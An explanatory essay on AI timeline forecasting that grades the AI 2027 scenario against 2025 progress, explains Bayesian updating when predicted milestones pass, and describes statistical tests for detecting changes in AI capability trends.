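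| Multiplier | How the team obtained it | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | Lowest average across categories | April 2028 | December 2029 |
| 65% | Headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | Mean of single predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 84% | Median of single predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

The AI Futures Project then adjusted this calculation because it expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. It first chose inputs for its new model that would reproduce the takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029 if growth did not slow. When it added the slowdown back, the takeoff ran from mid-2028 to mid-2030. That starts earlier than Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation, but he expected the takeoff to last about one year instead of two.

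### How far to trust the multiplier

The conversion assumes that events will keep running at the same fraction of the scenario's speed. By the end of 2025 only nine months had passed, so at 65% of the scenario's pace, progress was about three months behind. The formula extends that gap to 11 months for events the scenario places at the start of 2027 and 18 months for those at the end. If a one-time holdup had caused the gap, later events would still be only three months late.

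The 44% ratio for valuations lasted less than half a year. In a later exchange on the blog Second Thoughts about the grading, Lifland judged that valuations were back to about the scenario's level. The ratios could also underestimate later delays, because the scenario's 2027 events, unlike its 2025 events, depend on AI accelerating its own development. If that feedback is weaker than the scenario assumed, the later milestones could slip by much more than the 2025 benchmarks did.

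The result also depends heavily on what is measured. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment about six months after the scenario's publication, found events roughly one month behind, or moving at about 83% of the scenario's pace. Measured only by METR's time horizons, progress did not lag behind the corrected curve.

Other forecasters made some of the same errors as *AI 2027*. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of forecasts for the year. Respondents expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about a factor of two.

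Uplift is the weakest item in the average because nobody can observe it directly and the available studies disagree. In METR's randomized trial, experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. In a survey of Anthropic's technical staff, the median estimate was that AI doubled their coding productivity. After METR's trial, the AI Futures Project lowered its estimate of uplift for early 2025, but it still graded progress from the old, higher starting point. Kokotajlo explained on Second Thoughts that the trend line had roughly the expected slope but had shifted downward as a whole. In the same discussion, Lifland said the 17% meant that progress was 17% slower than predicted. That would be a multiplier of 83%, which is hard to reconcile with a late-2025 estimate close to the original starting value.

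A corrected estimate of the past thus affects the average as much as a real delay in capability does. With five equally weighted categories, raising uplift from 17% to 100% would increase the average from 65% to about 82% and move the start of the takeoff from December 2027 to May 2027.

### How much of the delay was slower progress

When AI 2027 appeared, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the superhuman coder was 2028, and he later forecast the AC for late 2029. If 2028 means the middle of the year, he moved his forecast back by about a year and a half. The true revision is probably somewhat larger, because the AC is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. The most familiar figure for the delay is a little over two and a half years, counted from March 2027, when the superhuman coder arrives in the scenario. About 15 months of that gap, or nearly half, is the difference between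 the scenario's date and his median at the time.

Most of Lifland's revision came from changes in method. In July 2025 he moved his median forecast for AGI from 2031 to 2033, citing corrections to the old model and METR's trial with developers. In November he moved it to 2035 because of early results from the new model. He did not cite a missed benchmark for either change.

The team attributed the remaining 0.6 years to slow growth in time horizons, and even this may be too much. The calculation used only 80% horizons, which left out the strong 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, estimated by METR at nearly five hours. METR had also judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model with a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, to be on trend. The evidence that AI progress had slowed in late 2025 was therefore weak, although capabilities had clearly not made the leap that the shortest forecasts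 needed. In December, Kokotajlo's intuition was that the events of *AI 2027* would take a year or two longer than in the story, but he went with the forecasting model instead.

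## How much a missed date should change a forecast

Kokotajlo and Lifland revised their forecasts in 2025 because of the pace of progress and errors in their model, more than a year before the date *AI 2027* gave for a superhuman coder. If an expected date passes and the event hasn't happened, that is another kind of evidence. Probability theory gives exact rules for using it, but the size of the revision depends on what the forecaster believed beforehand.

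### Three forecasts with the same median

Suppose three forecasters all give an AI milestone an even chance of arriving within two years. They agree on the median for different reasons, so a year without the milestone affects each forecast differently.

One believes that the hazard rate is constant and knows its size, as a physicist does for a radioactive atom. With a hazard of λ a year, the chance that nothing has happened after t years is:

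S(t) = e^(−λt)

If t years have already passed, the chance of waiting at least s more is S(t + s)/S(t), which equals e^(−λs) and so doesn't depend on t. Only a constant hazard has this "memoryless" property, as *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) notes. The median remaining wait is always two years, and the expected date slips by one year for each year of waiting.

Another forecaster also thinks the hazard is constant but doesn't know how large it is, so each year without an arrival is evidence that the hazard is low. Suppose the yearly chance is either 50% or 5%, and both seem equally likely at first. Three years without an arrival have a probability of 12.5% at the high rate and about 86% at the low one, so the forecaster should now put about 87% on the low rate. Although the true rate hasn't changed, the forecaster's estimate of the chance of arrival in the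 coming year falls from 27.5% to about 11%.

When the rate could have any size, a convenient formula for the probability that the event has not happened after t years is S(t) = b/(b + t). The median wait at the start is b, because S(b) is one half. After t years without the event, the median remaining wait is b + t, because (b + t)/(b + t + s) equals one half when s = b + t. Each year of waiting therefore adds a year to the remaining wait and moves the median forecast date two years later.

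The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things that have lasted a long time to last a long time more. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that it arises naturally from a constant hazard if the size of the hazard is uncertain. How far a forecast should slip depends on the amount of uncertainty. A blog post also called *The Lindy Effect* describes beliefs about the hazard rate with a gamma distribution, whose shape parameter α is larger when the beliefs are more concentrated. The median date then slips by 2^(1/α) years for each year that passes without the event. That is two years when α is 1, about 1.4 when α is 2, and close to one when the forecaster is nearly sure of the rate.

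The remaining forecaster expects the milestone at a particular time, perhaps because a trend line crosses some threshold then. Suppose the forecast is a normal distribution centred two years from now, with a standard deviation of one year. If two years pass without the milestone, only the right half of the distribution is left. Its median is 0.67 years past the centre, so the forecaster should expect to wait about eight more months. Under this forecast the hazard rises over time, and each year without the milestone shortens the expected remaining wait.

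Published AI forecasts are usually more lopsided than a bell curve. The lognormal forecast used earlier to illustrate April 2025 beliefs had its median in April 2029. Two years without a superhuman coder would move that median by about ten months, to early 2030. Another two years without one would move it by a further two years, to early 2032.

### When the forecaster may have the wrong model

Each of these forecasters assumes that one model is correct. A more careful forecaster might put 80% on the bell curve and 20% on the view that something else is needed, such as a method nobody has found yet. Suppose the second view implies a constant hazard and a median wait of 20 years.

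The probability of three years passing without the event was 15.9% under the bell curve and 90.1% under the 20-year view. Multiplying by the starting weights gives 0.8 × 0.159 = 0.127 for the bell curve and 0.2 × 0.901 = 0.180 for the 20-year view. The weight on the 20-year view therefore rises from 20% to 0.180/(0.127 + 0.180), or about 59%.

The table shows the median arrival date under each belief, in years from the original forecast. (The bell curve puts about 2% of its probability before the starting date, which these figures ignore.)

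| Belief | At the start | After 1 empty year | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard, size known | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Constant hazard, size unknown (b = 2) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Bell curve | 2 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.3 |
| 80% bell curve, 20% "something else is needed" | 2.3 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 7.6 | 21 |

For two years the mixed forecast moves almost as little as the bell curve. Over the next two, its median rises from about three years to 21. Such a large revision can be right even if nothing dramatic has happened, because the early dates have passed. The median is also a poor summary during the change. After three years, the forecaster thinks the milestone is probably either about five months or about two decades away, and the median of 4.6 more years is far from both.

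### The hope function

Falk, Lipson and Konold (1994), in *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search*, studied the same problem with a lost letter. There is an 80% chance that the letter is in a desk with eight drawers, and it is equally likely to be in any of them. Someone opens the drawers one at a time and finds nothing. With n drawers and a starting probability L₀ that the letter is in the desk, the probabilities after i empty drawers are:

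chance that it is in the desk = L₀(n − i) / (n − iL₀)

chance that it is in the next drawer = L₀ / (n − iL₀)

After four of the eight drawers turn out to be empty, the chance that the letter is in the desk has fallen from 80% to 67%, but the chance that it is in the next drawer has risen from 10% to 17%. After seven, both chances are 33%. Falk and colleagues give the example of police searching a neighbourhood house by house for an escaped prisoner. The officers are right to grow more alert at each door, even as it becomes less likely that the prisoner is in the neighbourhood.

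The mixed forecast has the same structure, with years in place of drawers. The probability it gives the bell curve falls steadily, from 80% to 41% after three years without arrival. The chance of arrival in the coming year rises from 32% after one such year to 48% after two, then drops to 37% after three and 12% after four. It drops because a bell curve has little probability in its final years, whereas the letter is as likely to be in the last drawer as in the first. A forecaster can therefore have good reason to doubt a short timeline more than before and still prepare more urgently for the next twelve months.

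People are bad at this kind of reasoning. Falk and colleagues gave 61 students problems about the desk and about a late-night bus that might have stopped running. Only 12 saw that the long-run chance falls while the short-run chance rises, and nobody got all the numbers right. About two thirds of the answers held fixed a probability that should have changed. Some students insisted that the chance of the letter being in the desk stayed at 80% no matter how many drawers were empty. Others kept each drawer at 10%, which made the chance of the letter being in the desk fall much too fast, to 40% after four empty drawers and 10% after seven.

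Redrawing the puzzle with ten drawers, two of them locked, helped by giving "somewhere else" a visible place. A third of a new group of 54 students solved this version, though none of them could apply the method to the bus. A forecaster can do the same as the locked drawers did by writing down at the start what else might be true and how likely it is.

### Laplace's rule and 64 years without AGI

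Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives an estimate of the chance that something will happen for the first time. If N attempts have all failed, and every possible success rate seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(N + 2).

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied this rule to AGI. Researchers usually date the field of AI from a meeting at Dartmouth in 1956. Counting each year up to 2020 as a failed attempt gives N = 64, so the chance of AGI in the next year is 1/66. The chance of 16 more failures is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or about 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%.

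Davidson rejected this estimate as too high. Before any attempts, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years, which is absurd for an ambitious research project. The answer also depends on an arbitrary choice of how much time counts as one attempt. If each month counts as an attempt instead of each year, the chance within ten years becomes 99%.

The fix was to let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year, using evidence such as how long other ambitious technologies have taken. If that chance is 1/N and the forecast is as sensitive to failure as in Laplace's rule, the chance of success in the next year, after n years without success, is 1/(N + n). This is the unknown-rate case with b = N − 1 and time counted in whole years. Davidson thought first-year chances between 1/1000 and 1/100 were reasonable and used 1/300 as the central value.

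If a forecaster starts with a yearly chance of 1/300, 64 years of failure lower it only to 1/364, a reduction of less than a fifth. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 4%, almost entirely because the initial chance was so low. A forecaster who never expected quick success learns little from its absence. Yet the median date moves by more than a century, from 2255 to 2383. The median of a heavy-tailed forecast can shift a great deal while its probabilities for the next few years barely change.

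Far more people and computing power go into AI now than in 1956, so calendar years may be a poor measure of how many attempts have been made at AGI. Davidson also counted attempts by researcher-years and by increases in computing power. Both were growing fast, so these versions fit many more attempts into the years before 2036. Davidson weighted all three versions together, put 10% on AGI being impossible, and reached a central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

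Davidson meant this method only as a starting point and deliberately left out any evidence of how close AI has come to AGI. It suits someone who since 1956 has learned only how much effort went into AI and that AGI hadn't arrived, whereas forecasters in 2025 had much more evidence.

### Why benchmark trends usually count for more

The strength of evidence depends on the ratio of its probabilities under the competing views. In the mixed forecast, one empty year had a probability of 84% under the bell curve and 97% under the 20-year view. The ratio is only 1.15, so the weight on the 20-year view rises from 20% to 22%.

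Now suppose that time horizons double every four months under the bell curve, an eightfold rise in a year, but every seven months under the 20-year view, a 3.3-fold rise. If METR's factor-of-two error bars are 95% intervals and the errors at the start and end of the year are independent, a measured rise of 3.3-fold is about five times as likely under the 20-year view as under the bell curve. Combined with the empty year, this result raises the probability of the 20-year view to about 58%, as much as three empty years would alone.

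An eightfold rise would cut the probability of the 20-year view to about 6%. The forecast would then move earlier, even though the milestone had been missed again.

Greenblatt's August 2025 revision for Redwood Research relied on this kind of evidence. He had not expected full automation of AI research by that summer, so he was not surprised when it didn't happen. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved by about two and a half years in the nine months after *AI 2027* appeared. Even under the unknown-rate formula, nine months of waiting would delay the median by only a year and a half, so about a year of that revision must have had other causes.

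Benchmarks are only as informative as their connection to the milestone. If time horizons kept doubling on schedule for years and companies still needed their human programmers, forecasters would have to doubt that connection. The milestone's absence would be strong evidence against it once the trend had passed the levels at which they expected the milestone.

### Why good revisions are unpredictable

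A forecaster who expects to be more pessimistic next month already has a reason to be more pessimistic today. Today's probability should therefore equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. The same rule applies to the mean arrival date.

The rule applies to the average revision, so the most common revision can still be a delay. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of occurring at the end of each year, so that the expected wait is ten years. Nine times in ten, the year ends without the event and the expected date moves one year later. One time in ten, the event occurs, nine years earlier than expected. The average revision is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9, which is zero. A perfectly good forecaster would therefore usually report several small delays in a row.

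The rule does not hold exactly for medians. In this example, the median moves later by an average of three or four months a year, even if the forecaster reasons flawlessly. AI forecasters mostly publish medians, so a slow drift towards later dates is not enough to show that they are biased.

*A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* collected repeated forecasts from well-known forecasters and found that most shortened their timelines in 2023 and 2024, lengthened them during 2025, and shortened them again in the first months of 2026. Its author took this history as a reason to update at once, as the rule requires, rather than wait for the next revision. Because these forecasters were all reacting to the same news, their moves in the same direction provide little more evidence of bias than a single forecaster's move would.

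An outsider can check a forecaster's revisions without knowing what the news was or how to interpret it, using a test from Augenblick and Rabin's *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019). For a yes-or-no question with current probability p, the test measures uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at certainty. It measures movement as the sum of the squared changes in the probability. If the forecaster updates correctly, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

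If the probability changes from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). For a correct forecaster, q equals p on average, so this difference averages zero.

Their example is the chance of getting two heads from two coin tosses. The chance starts at 25%, where uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to zero, and total movement is 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the chance rises to 50% and then goes to either zero or 100%, for a total movement of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the starting uncertainty.

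Large swings can therefore be evidence that a forecaster is updating incorrectly. From a 50% start, movement should average 0.25 by the time the answer is known, and Augenblick and Rabin show that correct updating has less than a 5% chance of producing a total above 2.69. About eleven swings between 25% and 75% would reach that total. They also applied the test to more than 3,000 people forecasting nearly 300 geopolitical events, and found about 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified.

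By this standard, Greenblatt's much-discussed changes are small. His probability of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 went from 25% to 15%, and later to just under 30%. The squares of those two changes add up to about 0.03, while someone starting at 25% should expect a total of about 0.19 before the deadline.

The test doesn't work on a series of expected dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of expected values could come from correct updating on some distribution, because an expected value alone gives no scale for judging whether a move is large. Readers therefore can't tell from a history such as "2027, then 2030, then 2028" whether a forecaster is overreacting. Checking that requires the forecaster to keep publishing a probability for one fixed deadline.

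### Is AI always 20 years away?

According to an old joke, human-level AI is always 20 years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, tested this against 95 predictions made since 1950. They found that 34 (36%) placed AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction. One explanation they discussed is that such a prediction makes a researcher's work seem relevant but can't be proved false within the researcher's current career.

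The best-known finding in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was that experts and non-experts made nearly identical predictions. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a misread spreadsheet column, which recorded how each prediction was made, not who made it. Armstrong then redid the comparison with the correct groups. The share of predictions falling 10 to 25 years ahead was 54% for AGI researchers, 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Predictions do cluster in that range, but the pattern is well short of universal, and it is weakest among the groups with the smallest stake in AGI.

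A forecast that always puts AGI 20 years away can be rational, because a known, constant hazard rate produces exactly that. But it becomes harder to justify over decades. If the median wait had been 20 years from 1956 onward, the chance of no AGI by 2020 would have been about 11%. Someone who began with a 20-year median but didn't know the hazard rate should by 2020 have expected a median remaining wait of 84 years, if the only evidence was that AGI hadn't arrived. To keep saying "20 years", a forecaster needed either great confidence in the hazard rate or real signs of progress.

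Recent forecasts could all still be wrong, but they don't fit the joke that AGI is always the same number of years away. According to the AI Futures Project's own list, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was roughly 52 years away in 2018, ten in late 2020 and about four and a half at the end of 2022. The median date then stayed at 2027 for two years, so the gap kept shrinking. Lifland's gap fell from about 39 years in 2021 to six in April 2025. Both gaps grew again during 2025, to about five years for Kokotajlo and nine for Lifland. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of five kinds of expert, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years.

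The charge is stronger against individuals who repeat a short deadline. A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* suspected the heads of AI companies of doing this and compared them with Elon Musk, who by the commenter's account promised fully self-driving cars within about a year nearly every year from 2015 to 2025. If each promise had even a 50% chance of coming true, the probability of ten failures in a row would be about one in a thousand. Five-year predictions take far longer to discredit this way, and the current ones from AI companies are too recent to judge.

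### Moving the date too little or too much

Forecasters can misjudge a delay by moving the date just far enough to avoid being wrong. A forecaster who considers only the bell curve can do this in good faith, by recalculating the median after every year in which the milestone isn't reached. After four such years, that median is about three months away. A forecaster who also allowed a 20% chance that something else was needed now has a median 17 years away. Both calculations are correct, but a delay this long had only a 2% chance under the bell curve. The first forecaster, like the students who kept the desk at 80%, never treats the failures as evidence against the model.

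The opposite error is to abandon a model over a delay it allowed for. The bell curve gave a 50% chance to two years passing without the event, so its weight in the mixed forecast should fall only from 80% to 68% when that happens. Critics who treat March 2027 as the decisive test of *AI 2027* would make this mistake about its authors' forecasts, which had later medians.

Both errors fit a more general tendency to react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, which *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. One quiet year early in a forecast is weak evidence, but it can easily set off a round of articles about cancelled predictions. If the forecast was two years, give or take one, a fourth year without the predicted event is strong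 evidence, but by then the forecaster may have grown used to explaining delays.

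## How statistical tests look for a change in trend

A few models above the old trend line could mean that progress has sped up, or they could be due to chance. To tell, statisticians measure how much better a trend that changes fits the data than one that doesn't, and estimate how often chance alone would produce an improvement that large. Economists developed most of these methods to test whether an economic relationship had shifted, for example after a policy change.

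### One line against two

Suppose a forecaster has time horizons for 12 models on a log scale and suspects that the trend changed after the sixth. The economist Gregory Chow published a test for this in 1960. The forecaster fits one straight line to all 12 points, squares each point's vertical distance from the line, and adds up the squares to get S₀. Next, the forecaster fits one line to the first six points and a separate line to the last six, and adds up their squared distances to get S₁. The Chow test compares the two totals:

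F = [(S₀ − S₁) / 2] / [S₁ / (n − 4)]

Here n is the number of points. One line has two parameters, a level and a slope, so two lines have four. The top of the fraction is therefore the improvement per extra parameter, and the bottom estimates the remaining scatter. If the trend hasn't changed, F should be around 1.

Say S₀ is 4 and S₁ is 1.5. Then F is (2.5/2)/(1.5/8), or about 6.7. If the trend were steady and the errors were independent and normally distributed, an F at least this large would occur about 2% of the time. This percentage is the p-value, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 5%.

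S₁ can never be larger than S₀. Laying both lines on top of the single line would make the totals equal, and the best-fitting pair must do at least as well as that. A better fit with two lines is therefore not evidence of a change in trend unless the improvement is large enough.

A large F also doesn't distinguish a one-time jump from faster growth, because each line has its own level and slope. To test only for a change in slope, a forecaster can require the two lines to meet at the break.

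### Searching for the date

The 2% figure holds only if the forecaster chose the date before looking at the data. People usually notice a bend in a chart and test for a break there, which amounts to trying every date and reporting the best one. With 12 models and at least three on each side, there are seven possible splits. If each has a 2% chance of an F of 6.7 or more, the chance that at least one does is between 2% and 14%. It is below 14% because neighbouring splits share most of their points and tend to give similar results.

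The remedy is to calculate F at every allowed date, take the largest value, and compare it with a higher threshold, based on the values that the largest F would reach by chance. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) traces this approach from Richard Quandt's proposal in 1960 to Donald Andrews's general treatment in 1993.

*Nonstationarity II*, a chapter of an online econometrics textbook, tests whether the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates predicted American economic growth equally well throughout 1962–2012. The F statistic for a break is largest at the end of 1980, at 6.65. For a date chosen in advance, an F of about 2.6 would be significant at the 5% level and 3.8 at the 1% level. Because this date was found by searching for the largest F, the thresholds rise to 4.71 and 6.02. The 1980 break exceeds both. An F of 4 would be significant at the 1%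 level for a date chosen in advance, but not even at the 5% level for one found by searching.

Researchers also have to leave out the ends of the record when they search for a break, because a line can closely fit almost any two or three points. Hansen (2012), in the lecture slides *Structural Breaks*, recommends searching only the middle 70% of the observations. This is a serious handicap for AI forecasters, who most want to know about the latest models. In a seven-year record with evenly spaced models, the rule would exclude any break in the last 13 months. Some tests allow breaks near the ends, but according to Casini and Perron they usually perform poorly on samples of realistic size.

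A search for one break can also miss a temporary speed-up. If growth accelerates and later returns to its old rate, the trend has two breaks, and Casini and Perron note that a single-break test has trouble detecting this pattern. AI progress could follow this pattern if the gains from rapidly expanding reinforcement learning turn out to be temporary, as Kokotajlo suspected in late 2025.

### The bootstrap and the BIC

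The standard thresholds are approximations for large samples, and a dozen AI models is not a large sample. They can also produce too many false alarms when an error in one observation tends to carry over to the next. One possible solution is a bootstrap, which replaces the published threshold with a simulation based on the researcher's own data:

1. Fit a single line and record how far each point lies from it.
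2. Create an artificial history with no break by starting from the line and adding distances drawn at random from that record.
3. Search the artificial history for a break exactly as before, and note the largest F.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.

The p-value is the share of artificial histories whose largest F is at least as big as the largest F in the real history. This corrects for the search because every artificial history goes through the same search. But drawing the distances one at a time assumes that the errors are unrelated. If the errors come in runs, the researcher has to draw neighbouring ones together.

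The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) instead charges a model for each parameter it uses:

BIC = n ln(S/n) + k ln(n)

S is the sum of squared distances, k is the number of parameters, and a lower score is better. In the example with 12 models, splitting the line lowers the first term by 12 × ln(4/1.5), or 11.8. The two extra parameters add a penalty of 2 × ln(12), or 5.0, which rises to 7.5 if the break date counts as another parameter. Two lines therefore have a lower BIC than one either way, even though the search might have raised the p-value to as much as 14%.

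The two methods can disagree because the BIC selects the model that better describes the data and doesn't limit false alarms to a chosen rate. In simulations that Casini and Perron review, testing for one additional break at a time gave better estimates of the number of breaks than criteria like the BIC, though this procedure sometimes stops too early.

### Why a smooth curve looks like a break

All these tests compare one line with two, but the true trend may be neither. Suppose 12 equally spaced points lie on the smoothly accelerating curve y = t², with no measurement error. Fitting separate lines to the first six and last six points removes 94% of the squared error left by a single line and gives an F of about 67. A researcher would report overwhelming evidence of a break at the midpoint, even though the curve has no break.

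This is because a short piece of a curve is nearly straight. For this curve, the average squared distance from the best-fitting line grows with the fourth power of the piece's length, so halving the length cuts this average to roughly a sixteenth.

*Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (Vera-Valdés, 2026) proves a general version of this result. For the supralinear trends it covers, which grow faster than a straight line, a line fitted to the later data is always steeper than one fitted to the earlier data. Splitting the data therefore removes a substantial share of the error however long the record gets, and F grows without limit. If the true trend is straight, that share shrinks towards zero and F stays bounded. With enough data, a test for breaks will thus almost certainly report a break in a smoothly accelerating trend and give a date for it, even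 though the trend did not change abruptly on that date.

A statistically significant break in an AI trend is therefore evidence that growth was not steady, but it doesn't show whether the change was sudden or gradual. This matters for forecasts because a lasting switch to a faster rate and a gradual acceleration can lead to very different time horizons within three years.

Vera-Valdés wanted to explain why climate researchers disagreed about whether global warming had sped up. One group had detected no surge in data up to 2023, and another had reported acceleration with over 98% confidence in data up to 2024. Vera-Valdés tested for curvature directly, by fitting curves to five temperature records for 1970–2025 and allowing for El Niño and changes in the sun. Acceleration was significant in all five. The quadratic curve's BIC was better than a straight line's by 41 to 106 points, but better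 than a gentler curve's by only 8 to 22, and the uncertainty ranges of the two curves' projections overlapped through 2050.

So 56 years of monthly data were enough to show that warming had sped up, but not to determine the shape of the acceleration. AI forecasters have a few dozen models over a much shorter period. They also can't remove much of the noise, and the climate result depended on doing so. When Vera-Valdés didn't adjust for El Niño and the sun but did correct for repeated testing, none of 2,160 tests with the two curves detected acceleration.

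### How long a real change takes to show

Suppose time horizons used to double every seven months and now double every four. A forecaster knows the old rate exactly and estimates the new slope from only six new models, released at equal intervals over 12 months. If METR's factor-of-two error bars are 95% intervals, the standard error of each measurement is about half a doubling.

On a log chart, the slopes are 1/4 and 1/7 of a doubling per month, so the difference to detect is:

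0.250 − 0.143 = 0.107

The standard error of a fitted slope is the error of one measurement divided by the square root of the summed squared distances between the release dates and their average. The average here is month 6, and the models lie 6, 3.6 and 1.2 months on either side of it:

2 × (6² + 3.6² + 1.2²) = 100.8

standard error of the slope = 0.5 / √100.8 = 0.0498

The two slopes are therefore 0.107/0.0498, or about 2.15, standard errors apart, so the expected result only just passes the usual threshold of 1.96. Because the estimate will vary around the true slope, the chance of a significant result after a full year is only 58%. If the six models come out over six months instead, every distance halves, the standard error doubles, and the gap shrinks to about 1.1 standard errors.

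The table applies the same calculation to other periods, always with six models, and to a smaller speed-up.

| Period covered by six models | Gap if doubling time falls to 4 months | Chance of detection | Gap if it falls to 5 months | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.08 standard errors | 19% | 0.57 | 8% |
| 12 months | 2.15 | 58% | 1.15 | 21% |
| 18 months | 3.23 | 90% | 1.72 | 41% |
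| 24 months | 4.30 | 99% | 2.29 | 63% |

Waiting longer helps more than testing more models. Doubling the period halves the standard error, while going from six to 12 models in the same year cuts it by about a quarter. Even 24 models in six months would give a gap of 1.9 standard errors.

In practice, forecasters also have to estimate the old slope, which makes a change harder to detect. If that estimate also came from six models over a year, the gap in the main example would fall from 2.15 to about 1.5 standard errors. Not knowing when the change began would also raise the threshold for detecting it.

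A faster test assumes that the forecaster knows exactly where the old line stood when the change began, and that the new line starts from the same point. The gap after a year is then 3.8 standard errors instead of 2.15, because the new models' height above the old line counts as evidence as well as the slope among them. But a one-time jump would also put the new models above the old line, so forecasters can learn that something has changed well before they can tell whether the growth rate has.

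### Simulated accelerations

Ho and colleagues, whose statistical method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index, used synthetic data with a known speed-up to test how soon they could detect it. In one example, they simulated 600 models released between 2020 and 2030. Capabilities rose linearly until the start of 2027 and then twice as fast, while new benchmarks kept getting harder at the old rate. They scored each model on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks and discarded scores too close to zero or 100%.

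They then estimated the models' capabilities from the scores alone. They fitted two connected lines, mainly to the models that were the best of their time, and placed the join where it best fit the data. They counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope exceeded the earlier one by a set ratio.

This method detected a doubled pace two to three months after it began when noise was moderate and every model sped up. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did. Noise mattered most, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. The size of the speed-up made little difference, and the method detected a fourfold acceleration only slightly sooner than a doubling.

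Three months is far shorter than the year or more in the calculation above, partly because the simulation had about 60 models a year instead of six. Its measurements were also more precise, with a typical error equal to one or two months of progress, compared with 3.5 months (half a doubling at the seven-month pace) in the calculation above.

The method also produces many false alarms. When Ho and colleagues simulated steady progress, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. A fixed ratio does not account for uncertainty in the two slopes, so a short, noisy stretch at the end of the record can easily exceed it. In its summary of the work, Epoch AI said the method reliably detects a doubled pace but left out the false-alarm rate. In the paper, Ho and colleagues call the method ad hoc and recommend it only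 for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation.

The three-month figure also depends on the pace changing abruptly, a limitation Epoch AI acknowledges. If the pace doubled gradually, the slope would change little at first, and detection would probably take longer.

### A scan of real AI models

In October 2026 a new benchmark let researchers run the largest-F search on real models. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI models design machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. The model being tested proposes experiments, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every run, carries them out. There are eight tasks, and each attempt at a task is limited to 40 hours on a single high-end AI chip.

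Jaffe and Sherburn calculated two measures from the same runs. The compute multiplier compares how much computing the best human expert and the model need to reach the same score, so a model that needs half as much has a multiplier of 2. The performance multiplier compares their final scores, regardless of how much computing they used.

One study searched for a break in each measure across 17 leading models, from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 5.5, with at least three models on either side of the break. It calculated p-values using a bootstrap with 3,000 artificial histories.

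| | Compute multiplier | Performance multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the largest F | 11 December 2025 | 11 December 2025 |
| Largest F | 26.5 | 7.2 |
| p-value | Below 0.001 | 0.12 |
| Doubling time | 14 months before, 3 months after | 14.6 months throughout |

The performance multiplier shows how much the correction for searching matters. If Jaffe and Sherburn had chosen 11 December as the break date in advance, a Chow test with an F of 7.2 and 17 models would have given a p-value of about 0.008, which most researchers would call strong evidence. But they searched 12 possible dates and used a bootstrap to correct for the search, which gave a p-value of 0.12, so they kept a single trend.

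A p-value of 0.12 doesn't show that the performance multiplier grew steadily, because a test on 17 models could easily miss a moderate change. The 95% interval for the multiplier's doubling time runs from 8.4 to 29.8 months. The results support the conclusion that models began to reach a given score with much less computing, but they don't clearly show that the models' best results improved any faster than before.

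The date of the break is less certain than its existence. Jaffe and Sherburn measured this uncertainty with another bootstrap, which repeatedly redrew the tasks and the runs. The break fell on 11 December, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2, in 48% of these draws. It fell on the release of GPT-5.4 in another 20%, and mostly on other nearby releases in the rest. A longer record would do little to narrow this down because, as Casini and Perron explain, only observations near a break help to date it.

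The scan also doesn't establish that the change was sudden. The compute multipliers lay above the single trend line at both ends of the period and below it in the middle, as they would on any curve that bends upward, even gradually. The earlier trend is also estimated from only six models, and the 95% interval for its doubling time is 6.6 to 54 months. The break itself was more robust, remaining significant in at least 91% of draws under nearly every variation that Jaffe and Sherburn tried, and in 82% when they left out the two newest models.

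### False alarms and late detection

Any rule that reduces false alarms also delays the detection of real changes. Vera-Valdés measured this delay by running the temperature test 432 times on each record, treating each month from 1990 to 2025 in turn as the latest available. At the usual 5% threshold, NASA's record first showed acceleration in data up to March 2016, but after a correction for repeated testing, it first did so in data up to September 2023. The delay was six to seven and a half years in the three records that still showed acceleration after the correction. The other two never passed the corrected threshold.

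Each time forecasters check for a new trend after a model release, they add another chance of a false alarm. But AI may progress too quickly for them to wait years for a corrected result.

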